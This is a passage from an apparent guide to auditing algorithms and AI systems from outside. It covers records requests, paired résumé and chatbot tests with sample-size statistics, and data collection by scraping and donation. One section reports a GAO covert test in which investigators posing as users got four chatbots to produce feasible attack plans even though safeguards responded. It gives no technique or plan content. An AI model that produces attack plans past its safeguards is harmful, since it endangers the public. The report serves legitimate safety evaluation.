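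The reporters also built profiles that combined several traits, based partly on interviews with people the city had investigated. When they gave everyone in the data the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26% crossed the threshold, over five times the share when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man. They had built these profiles from traits they knew raised scores, so the fivefold gap is close to a worst case and is a poor measure of the average difference between migrants and other recipients.

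#### How strong the findings are

The main gap in the evidence was the training labels, which recorded whether investigators had found each person breaking the rules. Rotterdam withheld them, so the reporters couldn't calculate false positive rates. They could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not that it was wrong about them more often. The city could have argued that those groups broke the rules more often, although past investigations may also have concentrated on them.

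The training data was a poor sample of welfare recipients. About half the people in it had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in a random sample. It included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model had learned to treat young people harshly from very few cases. The reporters tested the model by changing one trait at a time, which produced some unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. They repeated the tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results. One exception was that men became slightly more likely than women to be flagged in the simple comparison.

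The reporters quote the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who judged from a performance chart that the model was "essentially random guessing". The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks find a violation 21% of the time, checks guided by the model would find one about 32% of the time, so roughly two in three investigations would still find nothing.

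#### What the city did

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own testing had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it later decided that Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The reporters obtained the model after the suspension, so their audit did not cause it. *WIRED*'s account, in the version on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, attributes the suspension to government-backed auditors, who had found that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results.

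The source code contained a script for checking whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had never used the script, which is hard to reconcile with its claim to have tested for bias, unless it tested another way. The city was building a replacement model but declined to share details.

### Sweden's refusal

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, also uses machine learning to select people for fraud investigations. Over three years it refused reporters' requests for even basic material, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection. Lighthouse Reports had obtained the same kinds of documents in France, Spain and the Netherlands, and hadn't expected Sweden to be the hardest country to get them from.

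When the agency would not release data on the algorithm's selections, Lighthouse Reports got it from the agency's supervisor, Sweden's Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF), which had earlier obtained the data for its own review. Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* then tested the system against six standard measures of fairness, including false positive rates, as Computer Weekly reports. They found that it disproportionately targeted already marginalized groups.

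This evidence was in one respect better than the Rotterdam team's, because it included the results of investigations. But the reporters had no model to run, so they could measure how often the system wrongly selected people from different groups but not how changing a single trait affected the score.

They published in November 2024. Sweden's data protection authority took up the case in June 2025, and the welfare agency has since discontinued the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. Auditors who are refused records should therefore find out who else has a copy. Supervisors, national audit offices, courts and legislative committees often collect the same data and may have less reason to protect the system.

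### What to request about frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are private companies, so freedom-of-information laws don't apply to them directly. An auditor also couldn't repeat the Rotterdam investigation by asking one of their government customers for the model, because an agency that uses a frontier model through an API has no copy to hand over. The agency does have records of how it bought, instructed and used the model. Government bodies that test models may also hold the test results.

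Procurement files are the most conventional records to request. A requester can ask for the contract, security reviews, the tests the agency ran before accepting the product, and any terms on storing prompts or reporting failures. The request may also show that the agency ran no tests.

#### Prompts and chatbot logs

When an agency uses a general-purpose model for a particular decision, the prompt contains much of the agency's policy. In June 2025 ProPublica published an investigation of a tool that a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency had written to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The prompts told a language model to decide which contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It also misread the amounts, listing about 1,100 contracts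 at $34 million each when some were worth only thousands of dollars.

The engineer acknowledged mistakes and said that people reviewed the list before canceling anything. That is a fair reply to a claim that the software canceled contracts by itself, but it doesn't make the list accurate. ProPublica got the code from a source, not through a records request, but its story is still a good guide to what to request: the full prompt, the model and its version, how much of each document the model received, the model's answers, and what officials did with them.

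Officials' conversations with chatbots can be public records too. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT exchanges obtained under UK law from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department first refused a request for his whole ChatGPT history because it mixed personal and official use, but granted a narrower request for exchanges in his official capacity.

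Logs of an official's exchanges with a model are good evidence of what the official asked and how the model answered, but poor evidence of how the model usually behaves. One official's questions aren't a representative sample, and the company may have replaced the model by the time an auditor tries to repeat them. A requester should ask for dates and model names, though the agency may not have kept them.

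#### Government test reports and the White House framework

Government institutes have much better access to frontier models than the public, so their test reports would be valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it is subject to freedom-of-information law. But its reports may contain company secrets and instructions for dangerous tasks, which gives officials stronger grounds for refusal than Rotterdam had. Auditors could more realistically request administrative records, such as the dates of access, the versions tested and the agreement with the company.

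The main test of US records law in 2026 is a request for the government's rules for reviewing AI models, rather than for test results. According to Mondaq, an executive order of June 2 created a voluntary federal framework for access to certain advanced models before release. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework that month and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents its argument that the government is influencing which models companies can release, under rules the public can't see. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to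 publish the framework.

In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record: the framework's text, the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, the legal authority for the program, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government did so despite its September agreement with the non-profit. The government's grounds included national security, confidential business information, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege protecting internal deliberations.

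The refusal came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the entries. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The only legal authority the government cited was a draft executive order from May. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The earliest is from June 25, so officials were clearing partners at least five weeks before the date on the framework. No record in the index is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

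Some of the exemptions look stronger than others. Agencies ordinarily withhold customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, and a draft order is a typical deliberative document. The deliberation privilege fits the framework less well because it generally protects advice given before a decision, not a policy the government has adopted. The national security exemption may still cover the framework, and giving a classified document to selected companies doesn't by itself make it public. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6.

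The success of future requests may also depend on which office holds the records. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, have recently been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). US freedom-of-information law covers the Commerce Department, but not White House staff whose only job is to advise the president. A requester interested in the center's tests should therefore ask Commerce for its records, including what its staff sent to the White House.

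## Testing with invented users and matched applications

An auditor who can't get records can still produce evidence by running paired tests or sock-puppet audits. Both need only black-box access, though invented accounts may break a site's terms of service.

### Building matched inputs

The auditor first chooses a trait to test and a cue that could reveal it to the system. A name is the usual cue for race or gender, but it also conveys education, income and citizenship. If a test uses only a few names, the auditor cannot separate the effect of the group from that of the particular names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses at least 670 different full names for each combination of race and gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) takes another precaution by giving the male and female versions of an applicant the same surname within each racial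 group.

The next step is to check that the system detects the cue as intended. Keita and colleagues asked four language models to identify the racial or ethnic group behind a sample of their résumés. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. An auditor who skips this check may conclude that a model treats two groups equally when it didn't detect the cue.

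Everything else in the pair has to stay the same, which is harder with realistic cues. Besides names and pronouns, these résumés included descriptions that people tend to apply to men or women, such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Real résumés and references contain such wording, but it means a gap between the versions could come from the adjectives instead of the applicant's gender. The researchers needed a second experiment, with identical descriptions in both versions, to separate the two effects.

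### Randomizing, automating and recording: AdFisher

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) describes AdFisher, a program that runs sock-puppet audits of Google's ads. In its best-known experiment, AdFisher varied the gender of its invented users by setting it on Google's Ad Settings page, where users could see and edit what Google had inferred about them. Visiting websites popular with women would have signalled gender less precisely, because those sites also suggest other interests.

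Each simulated user was a fresh browser with no history or cookies. All of them ran on one machine, so location and internet address couldn't explain differences in the ads they saw. The machine could handle only ten browsers at a time, and the ads on offer changed from hour to hour. AdFisher therefore ran the browsers in blocks of ten, randomly setting half of each block to female and half to male. It compared users only with others in their block, so changes in the ads on offer affected both groups alike.

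Every browser visited 100 popular employment sites and then loaded pages of the *Times of India*, while AdFisher recorded the title and web address of each ad. In 45 hours it ran 100 blocks and collected 43,393 ads. Google showed a career-coaching service's ads for executive jobs paying over $200,000 to the simulated men 1,852 times and to the simulated women 318 times.

#### The permutation test

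Many standard tests are unsuited to those counts because they treat each ad as an independent observation. The ads weren't independent, since all the users drew on the same pool of ads and the same advertisers' budgets. AdFisher used a permutation test, which doesn't assume that the ads are independent.

The test requires one number that measures how different the two groups are. To get it, AdFisher trained a classifier on the ads that 900 of the users saw. The classifier then predicted the gender setting of the other 100 users from their ads with 93% accuracy. Training and testing on separate users matters because anyone who searches enough data for an ad shown more often to one group will find one by chance.

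If the gender setting had no effect on the ads, the labels "female" and "male" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them should make little difference to the classifier's score. AdFisher shuffled the labels within each block a million times and calculated the score again after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels:

p = (shuffles scoring at least as high as the real labels) / (all shuffles)

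There are 252 ways to divide ten users into two groups of five, so a single block could not produce a p-value below 1/252, or about 0.004. The ten blocks in the test set allow about 10²⁴ combinations, too many to try, so the program sampled them. The p-value was below 0.00005 after a correction for running five gender experiments.

Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July 2014. The coaching ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to simulated men, but the classifier's 55% accuracy was not statistically significant. The original result is therefore strong evidence that the setting affected ads in May 2014 but weak evidence of a lasting pattern. As in Sweeney's study of arrest ads, either Google or the advertiser could have been responsible. The method can show that an effect exists but can't rule one out. A null result may mean that the system treats both groups alike,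 that the test was too small, or that Google had spotted the simulated users.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot fails more often for one group of users than another, and suspects rates of 10% and 15%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The number of trials needed for each group is approximately

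n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

The auditor needs about 680 trials per group, or 1,360 in all. Halving the gap between groups roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the calculation divides by the square of the gap. Telling 10% from 12.5% takes about 2,500 per group.

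An auditor who sees no failures in 300 trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 1%. If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for p = 0.01. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this 95% limit. If millions of people use a chatbot, a failure rate just under 1% could still mean a great many failures.

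Both formulas assume independent trials. Sending one prompt 680 times shows only how the model answers that prompt, so an auditor who wants to learn how it treats a group of people should vary the names, tasks and wording. It's still worth repeating some identical requests, as Keita and colleagues did, to learn how much the answers to the same prompt vary.

### Testing a lender

The Student Borrower Protection Center, a US advocacy group, ran a small paired test on Upstart, an online lender whose model considered applicants' education. In *Educational Redlining* (2020), the group compared loan offers for borrowers who were identical except for their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University.

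The test showed that the choice of college could change the price. It couldn't show that Upstart charged Black borrowers more on average, because it covered few colleges and the group had no data on real applicants. Upstart rejected the accusation of bias and pointed to the fair-lending tests it reported to the federal consumer finance regulator. Those tests covered far more borrowers, but outsiders couldn't verify them.

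In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its lending model. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates than white applicants. The monitorship ended in 2024 with a disagreement over whether Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory version of the model. The original test was too narrow to measure these disparities, but it helped bring about an investigation that could measure them.

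### Testing hiring software

In 2021 reporters at the German public broadcaster Bavarian Broadcasting tested software from the Munich start-up Retorio that estimates job applicants' personalities from short videos. They found that glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background could change an applicant's scores. An actor can't repeat a performance exactly, so an auditor repeating this test would get more reliable evidence by editing the background of a single recording. Retorio replied that such things also count in an ordinary job interview. That may explain how the software came to respond to a bookshelf, but it gives no reason to think a bookshelf reveals anything about personality.

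In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea and colleagues (2022) tested tools that infer personality from written material. They submitted different material about the same person, rather than varying race or gender, and checked whether the scores stayed the same. They compared scores from people's LinkedIn profiles with scores from résumés that linked to those profiles. The correlation was 0.70 for emotional stability but only 0.16 for dominance.

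The two rounds were four months apart, which may account for some of the difference. However, the scores for résumés with links matched the old LinkedIn scores slightly better than they matched scores from two weeks earlier for résumés without identifying details. This suggests that the software was using the linked profile as well as the résumé. A stability test is useful to outsiders because very different scores for the same person show that at least one is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the person's true personality or later job performance.

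#### Bloomberg's ranking test

In March 2024 Bloomberg published a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on résumés for four jobs. Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* quotes the design. For each job the reporters had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name associated with one of eight groups (men and women who were Black, white, Hispanic or Asian), shuffled them and asked the model to rank the candidates. They repeated this 1,000 times for each job. Bloomberg reported that GPT-3.5 favored some groups' names enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination, according to the summary quoted in FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024).

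Lerner, who runs a company that sells interview practice, objected that Bloomberg had not tested for statistical significance. With 1,000 rankings and eight groups, an unbiased model would put each group first about 125 times, give or take ten. Black women's names came first for the software job 11% of the time, or about 110 times, which would not be unusual for an unbiased model. Lerner's own test found no significant bias in GPT-4 for any of the jobs, or in GPT-3.5 for software engineers and retail managers.

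The four-fifths rule, the usual US benchmark, makes the objection stronger. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the leading group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. But if a ranker picked among eight groups at random 1,000 times, the group picked most often would average about 141 picks and the group picked least often about 109, a ratio of 77%. An unbiased ranker would therefore often fail. The rule works badly when an auditor uses it to compare the highest and lowest of many groups without also checking whether chance could explain the gap.

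Lerner's claim that "ChatGPT isn't racist" is nevertheless too strong. The same analysis found strong evidence of bias in GPT-3.5 for two of the four jobs, financial analyst and HR specialist. GPT-4's result for HR specialists narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and Lerner acknowledges in a footnote that a larger test might find bias.

OpenAI replied, according to ZDNET, that businesses using its models often take further steps to reduce bias, such as adjusting the model or its instructions. This does limit the finding, since Bloomberg tested GPT without an employer's safeguards, but OpenAI's claim also needs testing. Karvonen and Marks (2025), as summarized by Keita and colleagues, found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context about the job. The resulting gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, in favor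 of Black and female candidates.

OpenAI has also tested how names affect its products, though it varied the user's name instead of an applicant's. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports no difference in the overall quality of answers across names that suggest different genders, races or ethnicities. It also reports that less than 1% of the differences that names did cause reflected a harmful stereotype. That figure is a share of the differences, not of all answers, so it doesn't show how often users get a stereotyped answer. The study drew on millions of real requests, which outsiders can't see.

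### Résumé tests of newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent test, found that the direction of bias has changed. The researchers gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs, and the models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, selected applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

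Gao and colleagues analyzed the pairs with McNemar's test. Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer carry no information about the gap, so the test uses only the rest. For GPT-3.5, the white-named applicant alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs (b) and the Black-named applicant alone in 443 (c):

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Each job posting appeared in four pairs, so the researchers repeated the analysis treating each posting as a single unit and reached the same conclusions.

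The evidence that newer models no longer favor white applicants is strong for this task, but the evidence about older ones comes from a single model. Most of the 14 models were small or cheap, the newest dated from April 2026, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. An employer using a current flagship model with reasoning might get different results. The researchers suspect that changes in later stages of training caused the reversal. That is plausible, but a paired test can't show whether they did.

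Asking for a different output can also reverse the result. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested selected women for interviews slightly more often than men. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3% on average. Both studies tested DeepSeek models, which favored women for interviews and men for pay, although the versions may differ.

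Part of the salary gap came from the wording of the résumés. When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptions for both genders, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. Changing only the descriptions, from those associated with women to those associated with men, raised the estimate in every case. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

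Tests with invented applicants also can't show how a tool treats real applicants. Stanford (2026) describes a study of real applications screened by AI hiring software. The totals across all jobs showed little bias, but 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to jobs where the tool recommended their group at less than 80% of the rate for the group it recommended most often. Real applicants differ in more than race, so these gaps alone don't prove that race changed any decision. A paired test that found no effect of names could still have missed the gaps, for instance if the software favored qualifications that fewer Black applicants had.

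### Testing chatbots with false claims

An auditor can use the same methods on a chatbot by varying the question instead of the person. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, tested whether chatbots repeat foreign propaganda. They chose 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened. The other treated the false story as true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, when Russia had shelled it.

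NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR then checked whether each answer challenged the falsehood at the start, analyzed it accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a "debunk", one that did none counted as a complete failure, and any other counted as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

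The best feature of NPR's design is that it also put the questions to four search engines, because a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have found otherwise. For this comparison, NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by that lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots, and the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either.

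The test is less useful for ranking the chatbots. With 30 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because each story supplied two of the questions.

Google said its products had done well but disputed the method, arguing that the questions were "rare" and that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links. The first objection doesn't undermine the results, because NPR was testing what happens when users ask about propaganda, not how often they see it. The second has more force for muddled answers. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Whether that counts as a failure is a matter of judgment, so an auditor should publish the grading rules and have a second person grade the answers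 without knowing which product wrote them.

Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions after NPR shared them with the company. The fix may help users, but nobody can now repeat that part of the test. An auditor should save every answer with its date, and can withhold some questions from the company to check later whether it fixed the general problem or only the examples it was shown.

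Another NewsGuard test varied only the language of the question. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims favorable to China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. By the formula above, an auditor needs about 390 answers per language to tell those rates apart reliably. Eleven tools and ten claims make only 110 combinations, so a test of this size needs several prompts for each claim or an analysis that compares matched answers, such as McNemar's test.

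How an auditor counts refusals can also change the result. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Refusing to discuss a false claim leaves the user uninformed, but repeating the claim is a different failure, so an auditor should report the two separately.

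Audit results are also hard to compare over time when the questions change. NewsGuard (2025) found that leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that each audit uses claims circulating that month. A lower rate a year later could therefore mean that the chatbots had improved or that the claims were easier. To tell which, an auditor would have to keep some questions the same.

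### The US government's covert test

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested whether chatbots would help plan an attack. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried two scenarios, one involving explosives and the other the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 as report GAO-27-108814, covers four of the most widely used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the investigators randomly assigned each platform to a scenario and labeled the results with letters instead of company names.

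All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and each took less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded in every case but did not stop the platforms from producing the plans. GAO concluded that the platforms could assemble existing information in hours instead of weeks or months. An auditor could measure that advantage by giving the same task to a second group with only a search engine. Bot Mutiny reports that officials from the four companies generally said they would keep improving safety.

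The result shows that these products can give such help, but it is poor evidence of how often they do. GAO ran only one test per platform, and a single success could come from a platform that gives the help almost every time or from one that gives it one time in ten. Trained investigators with hours to spend made the attempts, so the result doesn't show how often a casual user would succeed. The tests also don't show which company's safeguards are stronger, because GAO tried only one of the two scenarios on each platform.

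## Collecting real outputs by scraping and data donation

GAO's investigators wrote their own requests when they tested chatbots. Real users have their own histories and ask for things an auditor wouldn't think of. To learn how often a system causes harm, and to whom, an auditor needs the outputs those users received.

Research on PredPol, software that predicts where crime will occur, shows the difference between running an algorithm independently and collecting its real outputs. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime data from Oakland, California, and found that it would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods. But no police department had received those predictions, and PredPol says it advises against predicting drug crimes, so the company could dismiss the test as a misuse of its product. Journalists later obtained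 predictions that PredPol had delivered to police. Some departments were predicting drug crimes despite the company's stated advice, and Piscataway, New Jersey, had received nearly 9,600 such predictions.

### Exposed files: PredPol

Journalists from Gizmodo and The Markup got the data without PredPol's help. Links on the Los Angeles police website led to cloud storage that PredPol had left open without a password. The journalists downloaded the contents in June 2020 and again in January 2021. Downloading files this way can raise questions under computer-misuse law even when no password is required.

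The Markup (2021) reduced 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions to 5.9 million for 38. Some folders were empty, and others belonged to private security firms or covered an oil field in Venezuela. The reporters kept US police and sheriff's departments with at least six months of data, then discarded predictions from periods when a department was not using the software.

This last step dealt with the company's main objection. PredPol's chief executive said the files for at least 20 departments included "zombie reports", which the company had generated for internal testing after a department stopped using the software. The reporters offered to let him check their dates, but he instead offered them free use of the software on public crime data if they dropped the analysis. That would have left them with another simulation like Lum and Isaac's.

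In at least 84% of the jurisdictions, Black or Latino people made up a larger share of residents in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole. The chief executive replied that people in those areas reported more crime. The predictions alone can't settle that argument, because they show where the software sent police but not whether it should have.

A leak isn't a random sample either. The files lacked at least one department that appears to have been a customer. The census areas used to describe residents were also much larger than the 500-foot-wide boxes that the predictions covered, so a prediction for a shopping center's parking lot counted as one for the surrounding homes.

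The biggest gap was in data on what happened after each prediction. The reporters filed more than 100 public-records requests, but only two departments supplied any data on whether officers had visited the boxes. One was Plainfield, New Jersey, where The Markup later compared predictions with reported crimes. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that the software was right less than 1% of the time. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counts 23,760 predictions, each for one box during one police shift. A low hit rate is unsurprising for such small targets, so the most useful comparison is with boxes chosen at random or by experienced officers.

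### A paid panel: Citizen Browser

Facebook shows each user a different feed, so an auditor can't scrape one public version of it. For its Citizen Browser project, The Markup paid more than 1,000 people in 48 states to run a desktop application that used their Facebook accounts. One to three times a day, the application saved their home page and the groups and pages Facebook suggested. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) explains that software removed names, comments and personal photos before any journalist saw the data, and deleted the raw files after a month.

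Facebook had said, including under oath to Congress, that it would stop recommending political groups around the 2020 election. The Markup used the panel to test this promise, and in January 2021 it found 12 political groups among the 100 that Facebook recommended most often to panelists.

Internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked later confirmed the problem. According to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), Facebook began investigating on the day the story appeared. It found that some recommendation lists updated only every 24 to 48 hours. It had also classified groups by their last seven days of content, so a political group that went quiet for a week could be recommended again. The Markup had looked at groups' names, descriptions and rules as well as their posts. Facebook said only a small number of people had seen the recommendations.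 The panel was too small to confirm or rule this out.

About 95% of the people approached never joined, often because they didn't trust the software or lacked a suitable computer. Trump voters made up 28% of the panel but 47% of the electorate, and Latino people made up 6% of the panel but 16% of the population. These gaps would distort an estimate of how many Americans saw political recommendations, but they do little to weaken the finding that Facebook had broken its promise. The panel probably understated the problem, because Trump voters, whom it underrepresented, received more of these recommendations than Biden voters did.

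Researchers can also use a panel to check whether a fix lasts. The recommendations almost disappeared after Facebook's investigation, but between February and June just under a third of 2,315 panelists received at least one.

The method depends on web code that the company controls. In September 2021 Facebook added junk text to the accessibility tags that Citizen Browser and NYU's Ad Observatory, a similar project, used to identify posts. Citizen Browser's collection rate fell. The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021) reports that Facebook denied making the change to block research. An auditor should track how much data arrives each day, because otherwise a broken collection tool may look like a change in the feed.

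### Coordinated volunteers: Instacart

A shopper on Instacart, a grocery delivery service, can't tell whether other people see the same prices. In September 2025 Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, had volunteers compare prices at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how most participants joined a video call, selected the same store, added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts and sent in screenshots. Because everyone shopped at once, price changes over time couldn't explain the differences between shoppers. One group shopped from a single conference room and got similar results, so the shoppers' locations couldn't explain the differences either.

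The five tests involved 437 people and produced 193 usable submissions. Instacart offered 74% of the items at more than one price, and for those items the highest price averaged 13% more than the lowest. A dozen eggs from one Safeway store cost between $3.99 and $4.79.

Many of the volunteers were Consumer Reports members, and all of them could manage an hour-long online task with screenshots. This selection matters little for the finding that prices differed, but more for findings about who paid extra. The researchers found no meaningful differences by age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. That fits the company's statement that it assigned shoppers to prices at random, although 193 people across five stores are too few to rule out small differences.

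The report's best-known figure, a cost of about $1,200 a year for a family of four, is weaker. The researchers applied the 7% average variation in basket totals to Instacart's estimate that such a family spends $17,424 a year on groceries. But the 7% is roughly the gap between the highest and lowest totals, so a family would lose $1,200 only if it bought all its groceries on Instacart and always got the highest price instead of the lowest. That is unlikely if the company assigns prices at random.

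Instacart first replied that most customers saw the "standard price" and that only ten retailers ran such tests. The volunteers couldn't check the claim about standard prices, because they had no record of what the items would have cost without the tests. Instacart also said that retailers set their own prices. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then acknowledged scraping Target's public prices and adding a charge.

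Instacart ended the tests on December 22, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). In its announcement, the company conceded that the tests had fallen short of customers' expectations but denied that they were dynamic pricing or used personal data.

Screenshots can't show which data a price depends on, but a regulator can demand that information. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy on personalized pricing. Under the proposal, a company might break the law by failing to disclose that it uses personal data to set prices, if customers wouldn't expect it to (letter from the House Oversight Committee, 2026). In October the FTC ordered Instacart, Uber and seven other companies to document how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse any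 company of breaking the law (James, 2026).

### Pooled data requests: Uber pay

Uber's app doesn't tell drivers what passengers pay for each trip, and the company bars drivers from asking. But data protection law in the UK and EU entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested these records for UK drivers, who then volunteered them for research. This is a form of data donation, in which people share their own records of using a system so that researchers can pool them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records from 258 drivers covering about 1.5 million trips.

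They wanted to know what changed after February 2023, when Uber began to introduce dynamic pricing in the UK. Uber had previously taken a fixed 25% of each fare, but its share now varied by trip. Its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. The mean stayed at 25%, which supports Uber's claim that its overall share remained stable. The median was higher than the mean because Uber took much less than 25% on some trips and lost money on others.

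Drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and counting time spent waiting for jobs, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour.

A company can also change what its records mean. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, the field that had contained the passenger's fare no longer did, so the researchers had no figures for Uber's share in the year just before dynamic pricing. They estimate that what Uber kept per driver-hour, before its other costs, rose by 38%, but their baseline runs from January 2020 to February 2022. That period includes the pandemic and a year in which Uber's commission was still 20%, so dynamic pricing can't account for the whole increase.

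Binns and colleagues acknowledge that drivers who were already unhappy with Uber may have been more likely to volunteer, and that 258 drivers is a small share of the roughly 100,000 in the UK. They also say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of other changes at the time, such as the number of drivers. TaxiPoint quotes Uber's reply that it did not recognize the figures and that UK drivers had taken home more than £1 billion in three months, but that total doesn't show how much drivers earned per hour.

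The method gives outsiders a company's own records, but it takes a lot of work. Getting Uber to respond often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Each driver's data typically came in 40 to 45 files with no trip number to link them, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. They recommend working with specialist organizations and also seeking data through laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act.

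### Counting a chatbot's public posts: Grok

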